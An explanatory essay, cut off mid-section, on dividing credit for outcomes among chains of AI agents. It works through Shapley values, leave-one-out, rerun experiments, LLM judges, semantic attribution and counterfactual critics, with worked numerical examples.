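# Assigning credit for real-world outcomes across long chains of AI agent contributions

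## The problem, and one small chain worked out in numbers

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each contributor did to bring about a joint result. Economists meet it when partners split a profit, and machine-learning researchers meet it when a program loses a game after a hundred moves and gets no feedback until the end. A newer version concerns AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, use tools such as web search, and act on the results. Developers now connect many such agents, so that some search, some analyse, and some merge what the others wrote. The problem is to decide how much credit each agent should get for the single outcome they produce together.

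A chain is any sequence or graph of agents in which later agents read and build on what earlier ones produced. The simplest chain is a line, but most real ones branch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a coding system at the software company Cursor in which planner agents split a goal into pieces and pass them down a tree for worker agents to carry out. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its Antigravity coding tool, named agents work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier checks their work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to train agent teams, represents a run as a graph of events in which one agent starts another, delegates a task to it, exchanges messages with it, merges what it returns, and eventually stops. Any of these events could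 deserve credit or blame.

Suppose a food wholesaler asks a team of four AI agents whether to lock in next year's price for olive oil. Two searchers, A and B, look for news of the harvest, and both find the same government forecast of a poor crop. An analyst, C, reads the forecast and concludes that prices will rise. A formatter, D, puts the conclusion into the company's template. The purchasing manager reads the report in March and signs a fixed-price contract. By November, the contract has saved or lost the company money, depending on whether the market price has risen or fallen. That amount is the company's only measure of the work of the four agents and the manager, and it comes eight months after the decision.

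### What a final score leaves open

That number is consistent with many accounts of what happened. C may have reasoned well, or reasoned badly while an unforeseen export ban raised prices anyway. The manager might also have signed without any report.

A complete transcript of the run may not settle the matter either. Zhang (2026) proves this with a small example in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a companion survey on credit assignment for language models. An agent sends message 1 when a hidden coin lands heads and message 0 when it lands tails, and the outcome is always a success. In one possible world, message 0 would have failed on heads, while either message would have worked on tails, so sending 1 instead of 0 raises the chance of success by one half. In another, either message would have worked on heads, but message 1 would have failed on tails, so sending 1 lowers the chance of success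 by one half. Both worlds produce identical logs, so nobody who has only the text, the action and the outcome can recover even the sign of the message's effect, however many runs they collect.

The log does not show what the outcome would have been if one agent or message had been different. To find out, someone has to restore the situation and rerun it with that change, or make assumptions about the hidden state that cannot be confirmed from the log.

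Credit is harder to assign in longer runs. According to Zhang, an agent's run on an interactive task takes from ten to more than a hundred turns, where a turn is one call to the model plus the environment's response. In one reported set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A single bad score for a failed run penalizes a wrong tool call at turn 3 no more than each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

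Researchers distinguish structural credit assignment, which divides an outcome among agents, from temporal credit assignment, which divides it among moments. Here, the temporal question is whether the contract paid off because C decided early to trust the forecast or because C later calculated the price correctly. A lone chess program has only the temporal problem, while four forecasters who each submit one number for immediate averaging have only the structural one. The wholesaler has both, and they interact because A's message is also an early event in C's history, and C would have acted differently if A had written something else. The eight months between report and result add another temporal difficulty, since weather, tariffs and competitors all affect the price after the last agent has finished.

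Work on agent teams has so far concentrated on coarse units. Of the 84 works that Zhang had gathered by May 2026, 23 attach the training signal to whole agents and 10 to roles. Only two attach it to single messages, and only one of those explicitly estimates a message's counterfactual effect.

### What people want credit for

Credit has four main uses, each with different requirements. In training, a developer uses credit to change a model so that it repeats the behaviour that helped. In selection, the operator of a pool of agents uses it to decide which to keep, copy, fund or call on again. Payment turns credit into money or some other currency. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine agents that do research for different organisations and compensate one another for access to data, simulators or laboratory tools, and a robot that pays another robot for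 the time and energy spent on an errand. Diagnosis is the search for the agent or step that needs repair, usually after a failure.

The right way to assign credit depends on its use. Someone dividing a hundred dollars among agents needs credits that add up to a hundred dollars. For an engineer looking for faults, the blame can add up to more than 100%, because if either of two broken parts would have stopped the machine, both need fixing. An operator who plans to delete agents needs to know how the team will perform without them.

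Most of the terms used in training come from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving scores. The reward is the score. The policy is the probability with which the agent takes each possible action in each situation; for a language model, the policy is the model with its current weights. Training shifts the policy towards actions that earn more reward than usual. An action's advantage in a given situation is the expected reward after the agent takes it, minus the expected reward before the agent's choice is known. Suppose C, with the crop forecast in hand, recommends buying half the time and waiting half the time, and the team succeeds in 90 per cent of cases after "buy" and 30 per cent after "wait". The average is 60 per cent, so "buy" has an advantage of +0.3 and "wait" an advantage of −0.3.

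To compute such a figure for C, a developer must compare runs that differ in what C did. A simpler alternative is a shared team reward, which scores every agent by the final outcome. D then gets full marks for its formatting whenever olive oil goes up. But D's layout choices have no connection with the price of oil, so over enough runs its undeserved praise and blame cancel out, leaving the signal for the agents that affected the outcome. Several popular training methods make the same simplification within a single model's answer by giving every token the same advantage, and Zhang grants that this crude approximation works for shorter runs. However, a shared reward needs many runs for the noise to cancel, so a company that gets one olive-oil result a year will wait a long time.

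### Three ways to divide one success

The wholesaler's team is small enough to work out completely. Let the outcome be 1 if the company gets a contract that saves money and 0 if it does not. We assume the outcome is 1 exactly when C and at least one searcher take part. C needs the forecast, which either searcher can supply, and D doesn't affect the outcome.

A coalition is any subset of the agents, and v(S) is the outcome that would result if only the agents in coalition S took part. Four agents form sixteen coalitions, counting the empty one. Six of these succeed: A with C, B with C, A, B and C together, and each of those three with D added.

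Equal shares need no knowledge of v at all. Each agent gets 1/4, and the formatter earns as much as the analyst.

An agent's leave-one-out credit is the outcome with every agent present minus the outcome with that agent removed. Without A, B still supplies the forecast, so A's credit is 1 − 1 = 0. B's credit is 0 for the same reason. Without C, the outcome drops to 0, so C's credit is 1. D's credit is 0.

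The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, averages over many such comparisons. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it through a random line-up. The players arrive one at a time, with all orders equally likely. Each player's marginal contribution is the gain in the outcome when that player joins those already present, and the player's value is the average of these gains over all orders. Four agents can arrive in 24 orders. Since D never adds anything or affects what another agent adds, only the relative order of A, B and C matters. This leaves six cases, each representing four of the 24 orders.

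| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

A searcher adds something only if it comes after C and before the other searcher. C adds something in every order except the two in which C comes first. So the Shapley values of A, B, C and D are 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0.

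Nobody has to write out the orders one by one. The general formula, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, take apart term by term for their course on game theory, groups them by who is already present. For agent i in a team of n,

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ s! (n − s − 1)! [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and s is the number of agents in S. The square bracket holds i's marginal contribution to S. The members of S can have arrived before i in s! different orders, and the remaining agents can arrive afterwards in (n − s − 1)! orders. Dividing by n!, the number of orders in all, turns the total into an average. For A the bracket equals 1 in just two cases, when S is C alone and when S is C and D. The first accounts for 1! × 2! = 2 orders and the second for 2! × 1! = 2. Four orders out of 24 make 1/6.

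Why average over arrival orders, when the agents did not in fact arrive at random? The usual defence does not rest on the line-up at all. It rests on four conditions, or axioms, that one might want any division of credit to meet:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the outcome of the whole team.
- Symmetry: two agents who would add the same amount to every coalition of the others get equal credit.
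- Null agent: an agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team's score is the sum of two separate scores, each agent's credit for the total is the sum of its credits for the two parts.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms in every game. Shapley's own list, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, had three axioms because one of them covered both efficiency and the null-agent condition.

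In the olive-oil case, the axioms determine each agent's credit. A simpler game assigns a value of 1 to any coalition containing both A and C. By symmetry, efficiency and the null-agent condition, A and C must get 1/2 each and the others nothing. A second game does the same for B and C, who also get 1/2 each. A third assigns 1 only to coalitions containing A, B and C, who get 1/3 each. The wholesaler's outcome is the first game plus the second minus the third, because a coalition with all three agents would otherwise count twice. Additivity then gives A a credit of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, B the same, and C 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

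Additivity is the least obviously fair of the four axioms, and Jackson and colleagues point out that other axioms lead to other divisions. One alternative is the core, the set of divisions that leave no coalition able to do better on its own. A and C can produce the whole outcome without help, so they must receive at least 1 between them, and so must B and C. The only division of a total of 1 that meets both conditions gives everything to C. Leave-one-out gives the same answer, and a practical argument for it is that C can make the two searchers compete until each works for nothing.

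Shapley gave an example with the same structure. One trader owns a right-hand glove, two traders own a left-hand glove each, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. The Shapley value is .667 for the right glove and .167 for each left one, the same as for C and for A and B. Under pure competition the price of the oversupplied left gloves would be zero. Under the Shapley value their owners still get a small share, which shrinks as their number grows. With three left gloves, the right glove is worth .750 and each left glove .083. Similarly, a single searcher would get 1/2 of the credit, two redundant searchers would get 1/3 between them, and three would get 1/4 between them. Duplicating an agent therefore reduces the total credit for the work it does, even though that work is as necessary as before.

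### Acting on the numbers

Suppose the wholesaler tries to save money by removing every agent whose leave-one-out credit is 0. The credits for A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it removes A, B and D. C then has no forecast to read, and the outcome falls from 1 to 0.

Each of the three zeros correctly gives the effect of removing that agent while everyone else stays. The mistake is adding the three removals together. If the company had removed A first and then recalculated, B's leave-one-out credit would have risen from 0 to 1. This happens wherever there is redundancy, meaning that several agents supply the same thing. If the team had a second analyst as good as C, all five agents would have a leave-one-out credit of 0, even though the outcome would still be 1.

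The Shapley value does better here because only D scores zero, and the company can remove D without harming the outcome. More generally, in a team where no agent ever makes the outcome worse, an agent with a Shapley value of zero adds nothing to any coalition, so an operator can remove all such agents at once without loss. This guarantee holds only for a cutoff of exactly zero. An operator who drops everyone below 0.2 loses both searchers, the same result as with leave-one-out. A's value of 1/6 also doesn't mean that removing A would reduce the outcome by a sixth; removing only A doesn't reduce it at all. Shapley values divide up a success that has already happened. To learn how a smaller team would perform, an operator has to find v for that team. This matters more when selection is repeated, because each cut changes the next set of credits.

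Leave-one-out can also err in the opposite direction, by assigning too much credit. If the team had only searcher A and analyst C, each useless without the other, removing either would take the outcome from 1 to 0. Each would therefore get full credit, and the credits would sum to 2. Jackson and colleagues motivate the Shapley value with the general case, in which all n players are essential. Each player's marginal contribution to the full team is 1, so the credits sum to n, but the total to divide is only 1. The Shapley value gives each player 1/n. An engineer diagnosing the chain might still prefer the two scores of 1, which correctly show that it can break at either agent.

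### From four agents to ten thousand

Sixteen coalitions fit on a page, but present systems are far larger. Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. Zhang, who collected these figures, treats them as the company's account of what it deploys. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, the product page for the current K3 version, lists the same maximum of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. At Cursor, Lin reports hundreds of agents working at once on one codebase, with a peak of around 1,000 recorded changes per second. An earlier version of the system peaked at about 1,000 per hour.

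The largest public figure comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which reports that on the order of 10,000 agents, running concurrently, settled this question about the equations of fluid motion. They sent 2.7 million messages, wrote about 130 billion tokens, and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

At these sizes the arithmetic above stops being practical. A team of 300 has about 2 × 10^90 coalitions. Leave-one-out needs only one repeat run per agent, but for 10,000 agents at 88 hours a run, one after another, the repeats would take a century and use 1.3 quadrillion tokens. A single repeat per agent would also be weak evidence, because language models behave differently from run to run, and even the full team might fail to find the proof a second time. In practice, researchers have to estimate v(S) as an average over runs.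 They therefore sample a few coalitions, or restart a run from one chosen message, and accept some error.

The list of contributors can be uncertain too. OpenAI staff gave the Navier–Stokes agents the solution to a related problem, the Euler equations, which a separate team of nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. The staff also moved in agents from other problems, replaced the underlying model with a further-trained version partway through, and used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others.

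People outside the company also had a stake. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its search after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about the two of them, and it recognises their priority on one version of the Euler problem. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The Shapley formula takes the set of players as given, so before computing any credit, a person has to decide whether to include only the 10,000 agents, or also the Euler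 team, or the two mathematicians whose rumoured result prompted the search.

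## Measuring agents by running the team without them

The olive-oil example assumed that the value of every coalition was known. Nobody knows these values for a real team, so a developer has to change the team, run it again and compare the scores. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for sixteen small teams of language models and found that an agent's credit depends heavily on which change the developer makes.

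The University of Washington group used four benchmarks. PlanCraft contains crafting tasks modelled on Minecraft, and WorkBench contains office tasks involving calendars, email and customer records. In BrowseComp-Plus, agents answer research questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive-programming problems. Each team had four or five specialists running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On LiveCodeBench, the specialists were a Planner, a Coder, a Tester and a Reviewer, and only the Coder could edit the solution.

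For each benchmark, the researchers organised the team in four ways. Independent agents worked alone, and the system returned the first successful attempt. Decentralised agents shared their findings after each round. Centralised teams had an extra agent, the orchestrator, which handed out subtasks and wrote the final answer. The workers exchanged messages only with the orchestrator. Hybrid teams also had an orchestrator, but their workers could message one another too.

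To define a credit score, Lu and colleagues fix three things: what takes an agent's place, which coalitions to run, and what to score. The score is then

φ(i) = Σ w(S) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v is the team's average result and w(S) is the weight on each coalition. S here is the set of other agents that the experimenter has already changed, so a positive score means that changing agent i helped. For removal, the sign is therefore the reverse of the credit in the olive-oil example, and an indispensable agent has a large negative score. Putting all the weight on the empty set gives leave-one-out. The Shapley weights give equal total weight to sets of each size.

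### Four ways to change an agent

Removal deletes the agent. Model replacement keeps the agent's role, instructions and tools but swaps its language model for another, in this case OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Prompt improvement keeps the model and uses an automatic optimiser to rewrite the agent's instructions. Simulated removal leaves the team unchanged. A language model judge reads the record of the full run and predicts whether the team would have succeeded without the agent.

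Removal measures how much a team depends on having anyone in a position, replacement measures how much it matters which model fills that position, and prompt improvement measures how much better the agent could get with new instructions. These measures can give very different results for the same agent. The LiveCodeBench Coder had Shapley values of −0.62 and −0.64 under removal in the independent and decentralised teams, meaning that its absence lowered the success rate by more than 60 percentage points on average. A better prompt for the Coder added only 2 or 3 points. Removing an orchestrator lowered the result by 16 to 34 points, but giving it a different model changed the result by at most 4 points.

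The large removal scores are weak evidence of skill. Only the Coder can write to the file, so every coalition without the Coder fails, however good the other agents are. Even a mediocre Coder would get large removal scores.

This matters to anyone who uses credit to decide which agent to improve. *HiveMind* (2025) describes a system that chooses which agents get new prompts by their Shapley values, computed by removing agents from the team. Lu and colleagues compared its choices with rankings based on the effect of improving agents' prompts. When only the top-ranked agent got a new prompt, average success was 44.2% with HiveMind's method, 48.0% with leave-one-out on prompt improvement, and 49.1% with Shapley values on prompt improvement. However, the two better rankings require an improved prompt for every agent, so they help a developer choose which new prompts to use only after most of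 the work of writing them is done.

The researchers also removed the top-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on, on 200 new tasks per benchmark. Removing the first agent raised or preserved success in 12 of the 16 teams. On WorkBench, it added 3.5 points on average and cut token use by 26.5%, so some teams evidently did better without one of their agents. But on BrowseComp-Plus, removing even one agent lowered success, and on WorkBench, removing more agents reduced success by 10 to 24%.

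Replacing one to three models on WorkBench added 1.5 to 6.5 points and used 19 to 73% more tokens. On LiveCodeBench, success fell from 68.25% with one model replaced to 57.75% with four. Rewriting prompts brought the largest gains, 10.5 to 15 points on WorkBench. On PlanCraft, however, rewriting three agents' prompts gave 44.2% success, while rewriting all of them gave 41.5% and used a third more tokens.

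### Asking a judge to imagine the removal

Real removals are expensive. On PlanCraft, one round of leave-one-out across the four wirings cost $213, against about $3 for a judge.

The idea of simulating these reruns comes from Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*. In their debates, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After the last round, the experimenter tells the agents to disregard one participant and answer again. The number of tokens needed to repeat a debate of T rounds without one of its N agents grows with T × N², while the number needed for the extra round grows only with N.

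Their results were mixed. In one test on school mathematics, a GPT-3.5 agent debated with three weaker models. The group got 56.8% of the answers right with GPT-3.5 present and 32.0% when it never took part. When the experimenters told the weaker models to ignore GPT-3.5, the group still got 46.8%, presumably because its reasoning had already influenced their answers and the instruction didn't undo that.

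Lu and colleagues compared outside judges' predictions with real runs of every possible coalition. On PlanCraft, the judges misjudged 30 to 52% of instances, mostly because they predicted success where the reduced team failed. Larger models did no better, and GPT-5.4 overestimated more than GPT-5-mini. Giving the judges a detailed rubric, letting them revise their answers, or taking a majority vote of three judgments did not reliably help.

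Some judges ranked the coalitions fairly well. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between judged and real values was 0.67 to 0.80 in the centralised PlanCraft teams, close to the 0.76 to 0.86 that the researchers got by repeating real removals. It was between −0.08 and 0.14 in the hybrid teams. It was about −0.75 on BrowseComp-Plus with independent agents, where the real success rates were all very low but the judges put many of them between 20 and 50%. The judges came closest on LiveCodeBench with independent agents, where it is obvious from the record that a team without a Coder has no code.

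A developer who follows a judge's ranking can therefore make a team worse. Removing the agent that the judge ranked first lowered success in 11 of the 16 teams. This fits Zhang's coin example, in which no amount of logged text was enough to determine what a different message would have done. A judge can estimate the results of the missing runs from general knowledge, but in these tests its estimates were too optimistic.

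### Which coalitions to run

A team of five specialists and an orchestrator has 2⁶ − 1 = 63 non-empty coalitions, and each additional agent roughly doubles that number. Leave-one-out needs only seven configurations. Lu and colleagues found that methods using many coalitions used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. The saving is smaller when agents are removed than when their models are replaced, because with removal many of the skipped coalitions are small teams, which use few tokens.

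Leave-one-out, which takes less computation than Shapley, usually found the same key agents. When the researchers removed agents, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the Shapley rankings. They also changed agents in the order each method suggested and averaged success over all the steps. A typical average was 0.38, and leave-one-out trailed Shapley by only 0.004.

The methods agree partly because some teams fail whenever one particular agent is missing, and any sensible method puts that agent at one end of the ranking. When the researchers kept the essential agent in every coalition and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.113 on average. In WorkBench, two of the five specialists have the same role and tools, and adding the second brings no gain, just as with searchers A and B. Leave-one-out gave most of the WorkBench agents a score near zero, and its correlation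 with Shapley was only 0.50 in the independent team and 0.10 in the decentralised one. Results for a swarm with hundreds of interchangeable searchers would probably be closer to those from WorkBench than to those from LiveCodeBench.

An evaluator can estimate Shapley values for a larger team by averaging each agent's contribution over a random sample of arrival orders, running the team again each time an agent joins. The average is correct in expectation, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. Searcher A in the olive-oil team contributes 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so 100 sampled orders estimate its value of 0.167 with a standard error of about 0.037. Halving that error takes 400 orders. For a team of 300 agents, 100 orders require about 30,000 runs, before allowing for any randomness in the runs themselves.

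*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes to compute exact values for small teams and sample orders for larger ones. It first subtracts each agent's running cost from the outcome, so an expensive agent must contribute more to earn the same credit. It then uses the results to train a predictor that estimates, before the next task, which agents are worth calling. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, would shorten each run by replaying the original record up to the removed agent's first turn. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, have agents reason out their own shares from the record. However, the formula they print uses an agent's contribution to the full team in every term, and because the Shapley weights add up to 1, it reduces to leave-one-out.

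Two relatives of the Shapley value use what the developer knows about the team's structure. The Owen value divides the agents into groups and requires the members of each group to arrive one after another. Suppose the wholesaler puts A and B in a single group of searchers. Half the time the group arrives before C, who then adds 1. Otherwise C arrives first, and the next searcher to arrive adds 1. C therefore gets 1/2, and A and B get 1/4 each, compared with 2/3 and 1/6 each under the Shapley value. The searchers gain because their group counts once in the arrival order, however many members it has.

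The Myerson value accounts for which agents can communicate with each other. If a coalition splits into groups that cannot reach one another, its value is the sum of what each group could achieve separately. If the searchers could reach the analyst only through D, for example, the coalition of A and C would be worth nothing, and D would be as necessary as C. C and D would get 5/12 each, and A and B 1/12 each. In the decentralised and hybrid teams, every agent could write to every other, so the Myerson and Shapley values are identical. Overall, the average correlations among the Shapley, Owen and Myerson rankings ranged from 0.76 to 1, so in these small teams the choice among the three mattered less than the choice of what to change.

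### One medical team, two scores

Evaluators must also choose what to score. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical consultation in which a triage doctor assigns a case to specialists, a lead physician summarises their discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and the safety of the advice. All the agents initially ran on GPT-5-mini. The researchers switched one agent at a time to Qwen 3.5 and measured the effect on diagnostic accuracy and on answers to medical ethics questions.

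The two measures ranked the agents in nearly opposite orders. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain from any replacement. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.010 and the ethics score by 0.08. These are small tests, and with 100 diagnostic questions, a 0.010 change in accuracy amounts to one answer.

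Replacing the models behind the Specialist, the triage doctor and the reasoning reviewer together raised the ethics score by 4 points without reducing accuracy. When the researchers ranked agents by the same ethics scores and removed three of them instead, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points. The roles were evidently useful, even where a different model performed them better. An operator who judged this team only on accuracy would have had no reason to change the Specialist.

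### Tracing ideas through a single run

All these methods except the judge need repeated runs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proposes an alternative that needs only one run, the Semantic Shapley Value, which traces where each idea in the final answer came from.

They illustrate it with a 72-year-old patient who has chest pain and four agents, unrelated to the wholesaler's. Agent A extracts the patient's details and symptoms from the medical record. B concludes from these that the patient is having a heart attack and that the dose of anticoagulant should be halved because the patient weighs 50 kg. C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the record. D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription. The marking scheme awards 10 points for the diagnosis and 20 for the prescription.

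The method starts from the items that earn points. A language model called the analyser traces each item back through the statements that support it until it reaches statements with no earlier source, and records which agent made each step. The result is a logical formula in which the diagnosis requires either C alone or both A and B, and the prescription requires A, B and D. C can supply the diagnosis without A and B, but the prescription still requires them because the dose depends on them. The method removes such redundant routes before dividing the credit.

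We can calculate each agent's share by splitting the problem into simpler games, as we did for the olive-oil team. The diagnosis is a game for A and B, plus a game for C, minus a game for all three. A and B each get 10 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1.67 points, and C gets 10 × (1 − 1/3) = 6.67. A, B and D split the 20 points for the prescription equally, so each gets 6.67. In total, A and B get 8.33 points each, and C and D get 6.67 each.

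Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions with three agents. The exhaustive method scores all seven non-empty coalitions, while theirs makes one pass, which cuts model calls by 85.7%. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is higher when two methods rank more pairs of agents in the same order. The new method's correlation with the exhaustive one was 0.814, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a judge that estimated the shares directly. With four agents, the reduction in model calls rose to 93.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.665.

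This test favoured the method. The three agents worked on separate parts of the question without reading one another's work, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. They chose this design because it satisfies the conditions under which they can prove that the semantic and ordinary Shapley values are equal. The test doesn't show how well the method would work in a chain, where C's analysis depends on what A wrote.

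They did study four workflows with dependent agents, and compared each agent's semantic value with the damage from corrupting or leaving out that agent. The average rank correlation was 0.868 for medium and strong corruption and 0.810 for leaving an agent out. But in another workflow, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work. It had a very low semantic value, yet corrupting it caused a large loss. Similarly, the wholesaler's formatter, D, deserves no credit for the forecast but could ruin the report by dropping a minus sign.

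The results also depend on how the analyser reads the record. In one test case, two agents both attributed a patient's ulcers to the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. The marking scheme asked for an answer that the ulcers "may indicate" the disease. The analyser judged that the second agent's firm diagnosis didn't meet that wording, so the first agent got all the credit. When the researchers replaced the analyser, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with other models, the links between statements sometimes hardly overlapped with the original ones. With one replacement, the two sets had only about 6% of their links in common. The resulting rankings of agents were much more stable, with correlations from 0.816 to 0.959, because the analysers often split the same reasoning into different steps but assigned it to the same agent.

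The researchers also tested 160 of the links by deleting the supporting statements and having the next agent rewrite its message. In 149 cases, the supported idea disappeared. This is good evidence that most of the links the analyser reports are real, but the experiment could not detect links the analyser missed, such as a second source for the same idea.

### When an owner enters a copy

Both the repeated runs and the semantic method take the list of agents as given, but if different people own the agents, each owner can change that list. Yang and colleagues, who want to use Shapley values as training rewards, argue that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. The olive-oil team is a simple test of that claim.

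Suppose A's owner adds an exact clone of A. As in Shapley's example with three left gloves, C's value rises to 3/4, and the three searchers split the remaining 1/4 equally, getting 1/12 each. A's owner still gets 1/6 in total, but B loses half its credit without doing anything differently. If a stranger had entered the clone, the stranger would have received 1/12 for work the team already had.

| Change to the team | A's owner | B's owner | C's owner |
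|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| A adds a clone | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| C adds a clone | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| C splits its job between two agents, both needed | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/6 |

Cloning C has the opposite effect. The team then has two searchers and two analysts and needs one of each, so all four get 1/4. C's owner drops from 2/3 to 1/2 because C is no longer the only agent that can do its job.

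C's owner would do better to split the job between two agents, one that reads the forecast and one that draws the conclusion. Neither is useful without the other, and together they receive 5/6. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives the general formula for teams in which all n members are essential. An owner who splits one member into k essential parts raises their share from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). The paper also proves that no rule can both give exact Shapley values for the agents as reported and be immune to false names.

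Whether cloning an agent increases its owner's credit depends on the rest of the team. A's owner gains nothing from the first clone because C takes the credit that the searchers lose, and a second clone would reduce the owner's total to 3/20. In *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer the same data, either copy is enough, and each seller has a value of 1/2. When one of them enters a second copy, that seller's total rises to 2/3 and the other's falls to 1/3, because there is no scarce partner like C to take the credit the other seller loses. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) that the Shapley value is open to this manipulation in games with diminishing returns, where a member adds less the more members are already present. Splitting can also increase a seller's total in data markets, and Lee, Tang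 and colleagues call it a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025).

Han and colleagues examine the Banzhaf value as one remedy. It averages an agent's marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other agents, weighting each coalition equally. In the two-seller market, the copying seller's total credit stays at 1/2 after the copy is added. But the honest seller's credit still drops from 1/2 to 1/4, and the credits then sum to only 3/4, which is awkward when there is a fixed sum to divide.

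The Owen value can also solve this problem if the wholesaler groups agents by owner. A clone or a split then changes only how credit is divided within that owner's group, and the owners of A, B and C keep their original shares of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. But the wholesaler has to know which agents belong to the same owner, and an owner who enters clones for profit has an incentive to register them under different names.

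## Re-running a team from a single message

Removing or replacing an agent produces one score for everything it wrote during a run. But the same analyst can write a good message in one run and a poor one in the next, and a developer training it wants to encourage only the good one. To credit a single message, the developer has to keep the team and the situation the same and compare that message with others the agent could have written.

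### From default actions to learned critics

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer made comparisons of this kind around 2000, while designing rewards for large groups of learning programs. One of these rewards, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes as the wonderful life utility, is roughly the difference between the group's result and the result if the agent "had never existed". The name comes from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would have become without him. A close relative, the difference reward, replaces the agent's action and leaves the agent in place:

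D(i) = r(s, u) − r(s, u with agent i's action replaced by c)

Here s is the situation, u is the list of all the agents' actions, r is the team's reward, and c is a default action the designer picks in advance. The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so any change in i's action that raises D also raises the team's reward.

The amount of credit depends on the default. The analyst's team succeeds in 90% of cases after "buy" and 30% after "wait". With "wait" as the default, "buy" earns 0.6 and "wait" earns 0. With "buy" as the default, "buy" earns 0 and "wait" earns −0.6. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains how Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility avoids choosing a default by comparing the agent's action with its average action. If the analyst picks each option half the time, "buy" earns +0.3 and "wait" earns −0.3, the same as their advantages.

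Difference rewards need an extra simulation for every agent. Wolpert, in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, was already looking for ways to do without such reruns because they are often expensive. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced them with predictions. Their method, COMA, trained teams of units to fight battles in the video game StarCraft. During training, a neural network called the critic receives the state of the battle and every unit's action, and learns to predict the total reward that will follow, written Q. A unit's advantage is

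A(i) = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) Q(s, u with i's action replaced by u′)

where the sum runs over all the actions open to unit i, and π(u′) is the probability that it picks action u′. This has the same form as the aristocrat utility, but with predicted rewards. The network takes the other units' actions as input and gives one value for each of unit i's own actions. With five units and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs, while a network that listed every combination would need 100,000. On average, COMA did better than the other critic-based methods in the comparison.

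A StarCraft unit chooses from a short list of actions, but a language model's action is an entire message, and nobody can list all the messages it might have written. A developer can only sample a few of them and either predict how each would have turned out or run the team with it to find out.

### Running the alternatives to the end

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, re-run a team from a chosen message using a method called C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. The trace is the full record of a run. In their teams, every agent's input consists of text from that record, so loading the record up to a certain message restores the team to its state at that point.

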